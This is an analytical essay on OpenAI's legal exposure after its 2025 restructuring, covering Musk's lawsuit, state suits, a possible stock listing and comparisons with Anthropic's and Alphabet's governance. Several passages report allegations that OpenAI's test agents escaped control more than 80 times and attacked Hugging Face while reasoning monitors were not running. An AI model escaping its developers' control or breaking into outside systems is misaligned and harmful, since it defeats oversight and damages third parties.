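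Musk then told the court that if he won, he wanted the OpenAI nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion. The request was awkward because he was accusing OpenAI of looting that same charity. His expert had calculated the amount by multiplying the for-profit's value by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that the expert attributed to Musk's gifts.

On 7 April, less than three weeks before the trial, he replaced it with a different list:

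- the return of all "ill-gotten gains" to the charity
- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers
- continuing court supervision of OpenAI's product releases, fundraising and corporate transactions
- the unwinding of the October 2025 restructuring

The last request could have required a court to rule on the restructuring itself. In a filing three days later, OpenAI (2026) objected that Musk had neither tried to stop the final deal before it closed nor amended his complaint to challenge it afterwards. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, had testified that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself" but earlier restructurings. When the judge asked in March whether Musk would raise the October 2025 deal at trial, Musk's lawyer replied that Musk would raise only that it had happened.

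Musk had prepared a case about what OpenAI did with his money years earlier, and the restructuring was barely part of it. The account of the litigation by OpenAI's lawyers is detailed and hard to dismiss, although they were arguing for their client and overstated one point. They wrote that the two attorneys general had approved the deal, when both had only declined to object.

OpenAI also argued that court supervision would displace the attorneys general, who remained responsible for overseeing the nonprofit. It wrote that only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general can ask a California court to remove a charity's director, and that Musk was none of these.

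### Why Musk lost

Two claims reached the jury: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. OpenAI argued at trial that it had needed the capped-profit structure to pay for large-scale AI development, and that Musk himself had once supported commercial structures (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing, so they never had to decide which side was right. Musk sued in August 2024, and the three-year limit reported by Fortune (2026) reaches back to August 2021. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk occurred before 2021. Its for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first $1 billion investment both date from 2019.

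The jurors answered only two of the eight questions on their form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). Both answers concerned the time limit, so MLex's summary that OpenAI "did not breach" a charitable trust is too strong. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors didn't reach the question of whether Microsoft had helped with a breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its employees for a rival business.

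The jury was advisory, so the judge could have disagreed with it, but she accepted the verdict the same day (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)) and dismissed the claims, with a written ruling to follow. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). The court does not appear to have decided the appeal by early December.

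Musk is right that nobody ruled on the merits. But time limits protect people who rely on a structure that no one has challenged, and by 2024 OpenAI had employees, investors and partners who had relied on its structure for years. An appeal looks difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the date when a plaintiff learned or should have learned of a wrong is mostly a question of fact.

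The time-limit finding couldn't have covered the October 2025 restructuring, which took place more than fourteen months after Musk sued. The finding doesn't prevent the states from suing either. California law gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, much longer than Musk had. If those years are counted from the events themselves, California could sue over the 2019 subsidiary until 2029 and over the restructuring until 2035. California agreed not to oppose the restructuring but reserved its rights.

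The legal support for the restructuring is therefore a negotiated settlement with two regulators. In October 2025 the California Attorney General described a "robust investigation" and extensive negotiations that produced concessions. The states' decision not to sue doesn't show whether they concluded that the final structure served the mission or only that it was better than anything they could win after years in court.

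Musk's suit put a good deal of evidence on the public record, including Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed models and details of directors' outside investments.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026 the California Attorney General sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or endangers many people.

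In its fraud claim, California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and did not follow its own internal policies. The state's nuisance theory is that everyone with a computer on the internet now bears the cost of protection against OpenAI's experiments. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

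In September 2025, Bonta and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, wrote to OpenAI's board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it (MLex (2025)). Bonta sued over safety fourteen months later, but the opening paragraphs of the complaint, which summarize the state's case, don't mention OpenAI's mission, the restructuring agreements or charity law. They rely instead on laws that he could equally have used against Meta.

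There are good practical reasons for this. In a charity case, California would have to prove that the Foundation's directors neglected their duty, which requires evidence of what they knew and why they acted. Under the fraud theory, the state mainly has to compare what OpenAI told the public with what OpenAI did. The Unfair Competition Law also applies directly to the company, which ran the tests, while charity law reaches it only through the Foundation.

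The remedies California seeks are broader too. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state is also seeking civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The maximum would be far larger if the court counted every customer misled by a safety assurance. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either penalty.

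California could still bring the mission into the case. A plaintiff can base a claim of "unlawful" business practices on the breach of another law, which might include charity law. The state also alleges that OpenAI has a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If the company's directors made a safety decision in order to raise investors' returns, they broke the safety-and-security clause in its certificate. An allegation about culture doesn't prove that any director did this, but California can demand documents and testimony from OpenAI before a trial and may learn how the directors reached their decisions.

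OpenAI's known response so far is a statement to the press. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would continue to work with Bonta's office.

Other developers' models have broken into outside systems, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI was uniquely careless. But this is a poor answer to the fraud theory, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own testing.

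### The suit to stop frontier AI

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. Like California, they named both the OpenAI Foundation and the company as defendants and sued under the Unfair Competition Law.

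They object to five practices, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

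Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants' own leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and his description of superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The plaintiffs write that, unfortunately, the defendants are "not wrong" about these dangers.

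These statements are useful evidence that the companies knew about the risks, but they don't show that developing AGI is illegal. The plaintiffs will need a legal rule that prohibits it. Their hacking claim has a better chance because laws already prohibit unauthorised access to computers. However, most of those laws require intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count when an AI agent acts without instructions.

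OpenAI's mission barely matters under the plaintiffs' theory. They treat OpenAI the same way as Google and Meta, which are ordinary corporations, and they regard developing AGI as unlawful whatever the developer hopes to achieve. If a judge agreed, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that it wants AGI to benefit everyone.

One of the plaintiffs' lawyers works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the two groups that wrote Not For Private Gain's compliance review. That campaign relies on the mission, so standing is probably why the plaintiffs sued under a different law.

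Private plaintiffs can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. In a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, California's Supreme Court held that a nonprofit can meet this test if it spent resources to counter a practice that threatened its mission. The plaintiffs' mission, rather than OpenAI's, may therefore matter in the suit against OpenAI.

Bot Mutiny reports that no judge had ruled on the request by 13 November. It also describes a separate suit with nearly the opposite complaint, in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development. If a court accepted that theory, OpenAI might have trouble keeping its Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI, because the same objection could apply to any agreement between the two.

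### Consumer and injury claims

The remaining cases rely on established legal claims. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 for deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). At least eight other states have sued over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and dangerous advice to adults. Under strict liability, a seller is responsible for a defective product even if the seller was careful, so having a good mission is not a defence to that claim.

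On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. It is investigating whether AI companies have put consumers at risk in breach of federal consumer protection law, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general is also investigating OpenAI. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that New York's subpoena covers advertising, users' data and the treatment of minors.

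### A duty, a promise or a public statement

The cases treat the mission in very different ways:

| Case | Legal theory | Role of the mission | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk v. Altman | OpenAI broke the terms of a donor's gifts | Evidence of what those terms were | Dismissed as too late; Musk has announced an appeal |
| California v. OpenAI | Misleading safety assurances; public nuisance | None in the state's opening summary | Pending |
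| Public Citizen and others | Frontier AI development is an unlawful business practice | None apparent | Pending |
| State suits over ChatGPT | Deception, defective products, negligence | None apparent | Pending |

No court has ruled on what the mission legally requires of the OpenAI Foundation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could sue the directors for breaching their duty to the mission, but neither has. Their power to sue probably helped them in the 2025 negotiations, when OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control, so the duty has had some effect even without a judgment.

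Musk's claim that the mission was a promise to him as a donor got as far as a jury. The judge thought the evidence strong enough for a trial, although Musk had no clear written agreement to rely on. But this kind of claim protects only donors who attached terms to their gifts and sued in time. It also encourages a court to ask what one donor wanted in 2015, which may not be what the public needs from OpenAI now. OpenAI also no longer depends on gifts. Its shareholders bought stock in a company whose certificate states that its directors will balance shareholders' interests against others, so they can't easily complain that OpenAI promised them a charity.

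A mission can also mislead people who read it, and the states are now using deception as their legal theory. This theory works better against detailed claims than against a mission. Courts generally don't treat vague or aspirational statements as deceptive, because nobody can prove them false. OpenAI's aim to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" is highly aspirational. But a court can check whether a claim that staff constantly monitor a dangerous test is true.

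The wording that OpenAI removed from its tax form in November 2025 included both kinds of statement. The claim that it was building AI that "safely benefits humanity" would have been hard to prove false. "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" was closer to a statement of fact. After the restructuring, it would have been risky to say that about a business whose directors must consider shareholders' returns, and removing it gave critics one less statement to use in court.

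OpenAI can't reduce its legal exposure much further by rewording its mission. Even if it removed every mention of safety, SB 53 would still require it to publish detailed commitments that a state can compare with what happened.

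## What would a stock market listing change?

Listing OpenAI's shares wouldn't by itself take any power from the Foundation or change any director's duties. It would add many shareholders who bought for the returns and make federal lawsuits over misleading statements, including statements about safety, much easier to bring. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed publicly that the Foundation's powers would survive a listing.

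### Not in 2026

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration statement a US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it", the company wrote, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The article gave OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion. OpenAI had not chosen a date for the offering. It said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", but did not name them.

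The listing date then slipped. In late June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. On 19 August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (PYMNTS, 2026). On 11 September Altman ruled out 2026, telling Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of "everything happening with safety". *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) linked the remark to the public alarm after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused AI developers of moving irresponsibly fast.

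Private investors have since valued the company at $1.25 trillion, so price is no longer an obvious reason to wait. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published its S-1 or set a listing date. Under SEC practice, it must publish the S-1 at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors.

### What the Foundation keeps on paper

Selling shares to the public doesn't amend the company's certificate of incorporation. The Foundation would still appoint the directors through its Class N stock, the safety-and-security clause would still bind them, and the agreements with California and Delaware have no term that ends them when the company lists.

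But companies usually rewrite their certificates when they list, mainly to simplify their classes of stock, and the Foundation could lose rights in the process. The table applies the California agreement to the steps OpenAI might take.

| Step | Foundation's written approval? | 21 days' notice to the states? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling new ordinary shares | No | No |
| Amending the governance guidelines to suit a stock exchange | Yes | No |
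| Creating founders' shares that vote on electing directors | Yes, with some exceptions for Class B stock | If it changes control or materially weakens the Class N stock |
| Rewording the mission | Yes | Yes |
| Deleting the safety-and-security clause | Yes | Not clearly |
| Materially weakening the Class N stock | Yes, if it harms the Class N holder disproportionately | Yes |

The simplest kind of listing would therefore not trigger the 21-day notice. But it would hardly surprise the states, because OpenAI has agreed to meet with them regularly and Delaware is also entitled to be told about significant changes in governance.

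The Safety and Security Committee's (SSC) right to approve the company's safety decisions is the right most likely to be lost in a listing, because it depends on an unpublished contract between the company and the Foundation. Private companies' contracts with their shareholders often end automatically when the company lists. If this one did, the Foundation would be in breach of its promise to California. The state could sue, but that would help little if the company released a dangerous model in the meantime.

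In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first mission report that the Foundation's Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would both survive the listing. It also asked the Foundation to publish any written approval of the listing. The report does not appear to have come out, so both requests are still open. The Class N powers are probably safe, since only the Foundation can give them up.

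### What a stock exchange would require

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq normally require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and to have independent directors oversee pay and nominations. Both exempt a "controlled company", in which one holder has more than half the voting power for electing directors. OpenAI would almost certainly qualify, since the Foundation appoints all its directors. The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee, whose members must be independent.

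The exemption matters less for OpenAI than for most companies, because OpenAI has already promised California a majority-independent board and independent committees. The exchanges' definitions of independence could matter more. The California agreement leaves the company's board to judge who is independent, but the New York Stock Exchange also has a fixed test. A director who works for another business fails it if, in any of the past three years, that business paid the listed company more than $1 million or 2% of its own revenue, whichever is greater.

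OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI customer. If Sierra had $300 million in revenue (an invented figure) and paid OpenAI more than 2% of that, or $6 million, a year, Taylor would fail the New York Stock Exchange's test for independent directors. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the recipient's revenue, and Sierra's payments could hardly reach 5% of OpenAI's. OpenAI might therefore be able to keep calling Taylor independent by listing on Nasdaq.

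### The Foundation's shrinking share

Selling new shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI, but not necessarily the value of that stake. Suppose OpenAI sold $100 billion of new shares (another invented figure) when the company was worth $1.25 trillion. The Foundation's stake would fall from roughly 22% to a little over 20%, but it would still be worth about $275 billion because the company would have $100 billion more in cash.

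OpenAI's proposal that each AI company give the federal government a 5% stake could reduce the Foundation's stake more. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't said where its own 5% would come from. If the company issued new shares, every shareholder's percentage would fall by about a twentieth. If the shares came from the Foundation alone, it would lose more than a fifth of its holding, and the other investors would lose nothing.

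A listing would also make the Foundation's wealth much easier to spend, since it could sell shares on the market once any initial ban on sales by existing holders ended. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, warn investors that the Foundation could sell its entire stake and still control the board. Selling might help the mission, because a charity with its money in other investments would have less reason to put the company's growth above all else. But it would also have less to lose if the company were badly run.

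### When a statement about safety becomes a fact

Investors who buy in a public offering can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that anyone lied. Directors are personally liable unless they show they investigated properly. Rule 10b-5, another federal rule, also covers blog posts and interviews, but investors suing under it must prove intent or recklessness.

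Rule 10b-5, which prohibits misleading statements in securities trades, already applies when OpenAI sells shares privately. A public market would greatly increase the company's legal risk under the rule, because courts can presume that investors relied on the market price. Thousands of investors can then sue together without each proving that they read the misleading statement.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Courts dismiss claims over statements too vague to meet that standard. In 2017, the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard over its ethics code, which its chief executive had praised and then violated. The judges called such a code "inherently aspirational". But after an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, a court in West Virginia let investors sue over the company's claims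 about its safety record. Massey had published accident rates, which investors could compare with what had happened in its mines.

Consider two sentences that OpenAI might put in its registration statement:

- "Our mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."
- "Automated monitors check our models' reasoning during every internal test of their hacking ability." (This one is invented.)

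An investor would almost certainly lose a suit over the mission sentence, because it states a purpose that OpenAI could sincerely have while doing a great deal of harm. That would change if OpenAI added that the mission comes before profit in every decision. A court could compare that claim with the company's certificate of incorporation and find it false, since on most matters the directors only have to balance the two.

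The sentence about monitors is a statement of fact, and OpenAI wasn't running such monitors during the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. If the sentence had appeared in a registration statement that took effect during those tests, it would have been false, whether or not the executives who signed the filing knew. Investors would still have to show that the false statement was material, and OpenAI could reduce the damages by proving that the share price had fallen for other reasons.

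Promises about the future are harder to classify. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches the highest danger level in certain fields. Breaking that promise later wouldn't by itself make the original statement false. Investors would have to show that OpenAI never meant to keep it, or was already ignoring it. Federal law gives companies extra protection for forecasts, but not in an initial public offering, so OpenAI's lawyers will probably want few such promises in the S-1.

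Warnings alone wouldn't solve the problem. In 2021 the same western appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for presenting privacy failures as a risk when it already knew about one. If OpenAI warned that its agents "could" escape during testing, investors would cite California's allegation that the company had admitted losing control of them more than 80 times.

Even a successful suit would be an odd way to enforce a mission. It would compensate investors for a fall in the share price, so a false safety claim that didn't affect the price would cost OpenAI nothing. Unless insurers paid, the company would pay the damages, and the Foundation, as a shareholder, would bear about a fifth of the cost.

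### The letters to the SEC

Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine others wrote to the SEC on 12 May 2026, before OpenAI announced its filing, because they were concerned about public employees' pensions. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) quotes their argument that state funds would be "forced buyers" once OpenAI was added to the pooled investments those funds hold. Knudsen and the others asked for full disclosure of conflicts of interest, important relationships and executives' transactions.

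The attorneys general also accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing" and wrote that the SEC "must not permit that apparent misconduct to persist", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. The SEC can't easily do all that they ask. Its main job in an offering is to make sure that investors get accurate information. It can hold up a registration statement that is incomplete or misleading, but it generally can't refuse one because it disapproves of the chief executive's investments.

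EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, sent the SEC its own letter. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to the coalition, say it asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose each of its governance risks and what each could cost investors. They argue that the SEC should pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI makes these disclosures, and they object to proposed SEC rules that would reduce disclosure for the most highly valued offerings.

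Some of their claims are too strong. The company's board makes many safety decisions, which the SSC can overrule, so the Foundation doesn't have the sole authority they describe. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms of the restructuring, but its findings aren't public, so the claim that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value is also too strong. But they are right that a dispute over the price is a risk for investors, because a court could order the company to give the Foundation more shares if it found that the Foundation had received too little.

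The mission's defenders describe it to investors as a "structural liability". This is a slightly odd tactic for them, but it could help the mission. If OpenAI prominently warned stock buyers that its directors must ignore stockholders' returns on safety issues, those buyers would find it hard to complain when the directors did so.

### Pressure and disclosure

Investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, Garfinkle notes, and already expect a return. After a listing, the share price would reflect their expectations every trading day. If the SSC delayed an important model, the price could fall within minutes, along with the value of the stock that staff receive as pay. That could give staff a reason to oppose the delay, and in 2023 they showed they could reverse a board decision.

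A listing would put pressure on OpenAI's directors mostly through the share price. Public shareholders would find it hard to assemble the two-thirds vote needed to remove a director, especially if unvoted shares count against removal. But directors may lawfully give the share price considerable weight when they decide on pricing, lobbying or research budgets. They cannot lawfully do so on safety issues, but they would all know how much a delay had cost shareholders.

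A listing would let outsiders check several things they currently can't. OpenAI would have to file its certificate and bylaws, name the members of its board committees, identify its independent directors and describe its policy on insiders' deals. It would also have to report significant transactions in which directors or executives have an interest, which should cover many of Altman's dealings. It might also have to file the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, if its lawyers considered the contract material. Once OpenAI was listed, investors would need only $2 million in shares to sue over the balancing duty.

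These documents would reveal much more about who controls OpenAI than about how it handles safety. OpenAI wouldn't have to publish the SSC's minutes or report a near miss that was unlikely to affect its finances. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a company shouldn't disclose a risk of catastrophe and then sell shares before any public authority can evaluate the risk or stop deployment. Securities law allows this as long as the company describes the danger accurately. California and Delaware can sue to enforce OpenAI's safety commitments, but OpenAI doesn't need either state's approval to release a model.

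A listing would probably make it easier to police conflicts of interest and broken promises, but harder for directors to give up profit voluntarily. The required disclosures would do more for safety if OpenAI also reported each time the SSC delayed a model and why, which the SEC's rules don't specifically require.

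## Do other structures hold a company to its mission more firmly?

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, listed its shares in November 2026 under a structure that serves much the same purpose as OpenAI's. It is firmer in one respect, because the people who choose most of Anthropic's directors don't sit on its board and have no financial interest in the company. But its directors only have to balance the mission against profit, even on safety, and no charity regulator enforces the mission. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, has no legal duty to a mission.

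| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation chooses all of them | A trust chooses four of seven; the founders in effect choose the other three | Shareholders, though Google's two founders have long held just over half the votes |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | On safety and security issues only | No, directors balance them | No |
| Who can enforce the mission | Two attorneys general, mostly through the Foundation; holders of 2% of the shares | Holders of $2 million in shares | Nobody |
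| What it takes to change the mission | An amendment that the Foundation approves in writing, after notice to both states | Normally the board and a majority of the shareholder vote | New text on a website |

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a Delaware PBC. Its stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its listing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with seats for five trustees, holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). One of the four directors the trust chooses needs further approval.

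Another special share belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which decides the other three board seats. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but their stock has no vote on general matters. Anthropic calls this stock Class N, the same name OpenAI uses for the stock that controls its board. People who bought shares in the listing can vote, but Anthropic warns in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

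No trustee is a company director, so the trust avoids the worst weakness of OpenAI's arrangement, the overlap between its two boards. Its share carries no claim on profits, so the trust's wealth does not depend on the share price.

But the trust can do much less than the Foundation. Its trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so their influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but its members are company directors who owe the ordinary balancing duty. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), by contrast, acts for a charity and can halt a release.

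In the earlier invented case, where delaying a suspicious model would cost $400 million, OpenAI's directors would not be allowed to consider the cost to stockholders. Anthropic's directors would have to consider it, though they could decide that caution matters more. If they released the model and the trustees disagreed, the trustees could replace the directors they had chosen, but probably too late to affect that release.

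The trust also has to keep its seats filled. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. For about five months, the trust therefore lacked the board majority it had the right to choose. The board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties.

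The four trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; a physicist; and the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems a fair description of its current members. OpenAI's Foundation has two directors who research AI safety, Zico Kolter and, since September 2026, Paul Christiano.

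### Who can overrule the trust, or rewrite the mission

Anthropic's trust has always had an override. An earlier analysis, *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, quoted the company's statement that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and objected that nobody could assess this without knowing how large the majorities had to be. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust together. If that is right, the founders and employees can overrule the trust that oversees them more easily than outside investors can. At OpenAI, only the Foundation can give up its power to appoint directors.

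The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share does not expire. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms make it harder for a hostile buyer to replace a board quickly.

Anthropic has already changed its mission once. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation committed the company to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), and later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware's default rules, another change would need a board resolution and a majority of the shareholder vote. If all the trust's seats were filled, its directors could block the change, and so could the founders. OpenAI's mission is somewhat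 harder to change, because the Foundation must approve any new wording and charity law limits what it can approve.

The larger difference is in enforcement. The trust is a private arrangement, and under its original design the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders could enforce it. Neither has a duty to represent the public. California and Delaware can sue Anthropic under general business law, but no charity they supervise controls the company, and they have no agreements with it like OpenAI's restructuring agreements.

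At least for now, small investors can sue over the mission more easily at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Because Anthropic is listed, stockholders with $2 million in shares (about 22,500 shares at the closing price on 20 November) can sue its directors for failing to balance the three interests. At OpenAI, the same claim requires 2% of the company. However, experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures public benefit.

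### A mission on a website

Google DeepMind's mission, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", is close to OpenAI's. But its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation, so Alphabet's directors can pursue that mission only in ways they can justify by the long-run interests of stockholders. For example, they could reasonably conclude that an AI disaster would be bad for business.

Google put another famous promise, "Don't Be Evil", in its prospectus when it went public in 2004. The promise wasn't legally binding, according to ABC News. Alphabet's founders could use their votes to elect directors who care about DeepMind's mission, but nothing obliges them to. Anthropic relies on its founders in much the same way for the three board seats the trust doesn't fill.

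### What earlier charities kept

In his February 2026 article, Ebrahim names three alternatives he believes would have served the public better than OpenAI's restructuring. The first is Health Net, a nonprofit health plan in California that became a for-profit insurer in 1992. Regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a health foundation. Ebrahim writes that the transfer gave this foundation, unlike OpenAI's, majority control.

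Ebrahim seems to be wrong about the foundation's control of Health Net. In the 1990s, securities filings by Health Net's successor described the foundation's shares as non-voting, so the foundation held most of the insurer's value but could not choose its board. The foundation, now called The California Wellness Foundation, still makes grants for health. Health Net became an ordinary insurer, and Centene, a larger one, bought it in 2016. Ebrahim also equates stock with control at OpenAI, writing that the nonprofit's board gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. The board gave up a great deal, but it still appoints every director of the company.

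Although Health Net is therefore a good precedent for getting a fair price, it is a poor one for keeping a business to its mission. A health charity can use the money it receives to pay any clinic to treat people. OpenAI's charity exists to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and it can't buy influence over a leading AI developer from just anyone.

Ebrahim's second example is The Philadelphia Inquirer, which became a PBC in 2016 and belongs to a nonprofit, the Lenfest Institute. The newspaper's directors have no outside shareholders pressing them for returns. Ebrahim says this lets the newspaper attract investment without compromising its purpose. But a company that a nonprofit owns outright can't sell much stock without giving up that advantage, and a leading AI developer can't get by on the subscriptions, advertising and gifts that can sustain a local newspaper.

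The third alternative came from a coalition of California nonprofits, which wanted the attorney general to make OpenAI transfer all its assets to an independent nonprofit. Neither state required this. Depending on how it was done, the transfer could have solved the problem of directors who serve on both boards, because a new charity with the same powers would have had its own directors.

OpenAI's Foundation holds both a valuable stake in the company and control of it. Anthropic separates the two. It put about 5% of its stock, worth roughly $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund whose shares have no votes. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors has no financial stake in the company.

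### Does similar conduct show that structure doesn't matter?

If legal structure matters, companies with different structures should behave differently. Lévesque's study compares the structures of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, assesses their practices, and considers what could make them keep to their missions. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published it on 19 November 2026. Lévesque finds that all three companies start from the idea that AI's effects are too important to leave to "purely corporate incentives", but end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

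Lévesque attributes this to the need for capital. Training and running AI systems is so expensive that companies have to keep raising money, even when their revenue is growing fast. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

That loss is modest, and Anthropic's spending commitments are stronger evidence for the argument. Zinner estimates them at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September. A company with commitments this large would find it hard to hold back its main product for a year, no matter who chose its directors.

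The three companies compete in the same market and also have financial ties. Google owns part of Anthropic, and Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft and Nvidia, which own stakes in OpenAI, bought Anthropic stock in a private sale alongside the listing. If companies under so much common pressure behave alike, their structures may still have some effect, but it is smaller than the effect of the pressure.

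These structures also require little. On most questions, the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic may lawfully choose profit after weighing the mission against it, so choosing profit doesn't mean the structure has failed. Finding out whether a strict duty changes conduct would require studying a company that has one.

The nearest example is OpenAI before October 2025, when its operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. That history mostly supports Lévesque, since OpenAI dropped the rule in a restructuring its investors wanted. The best evidence against Lévesque's view is that the two attorneys general could press OpenAI to keep the charity in control, because the business belonged to a charity with a binding purpose. If Alphabet rewrote DeepMind's mission, no official would have a comparable power to object.

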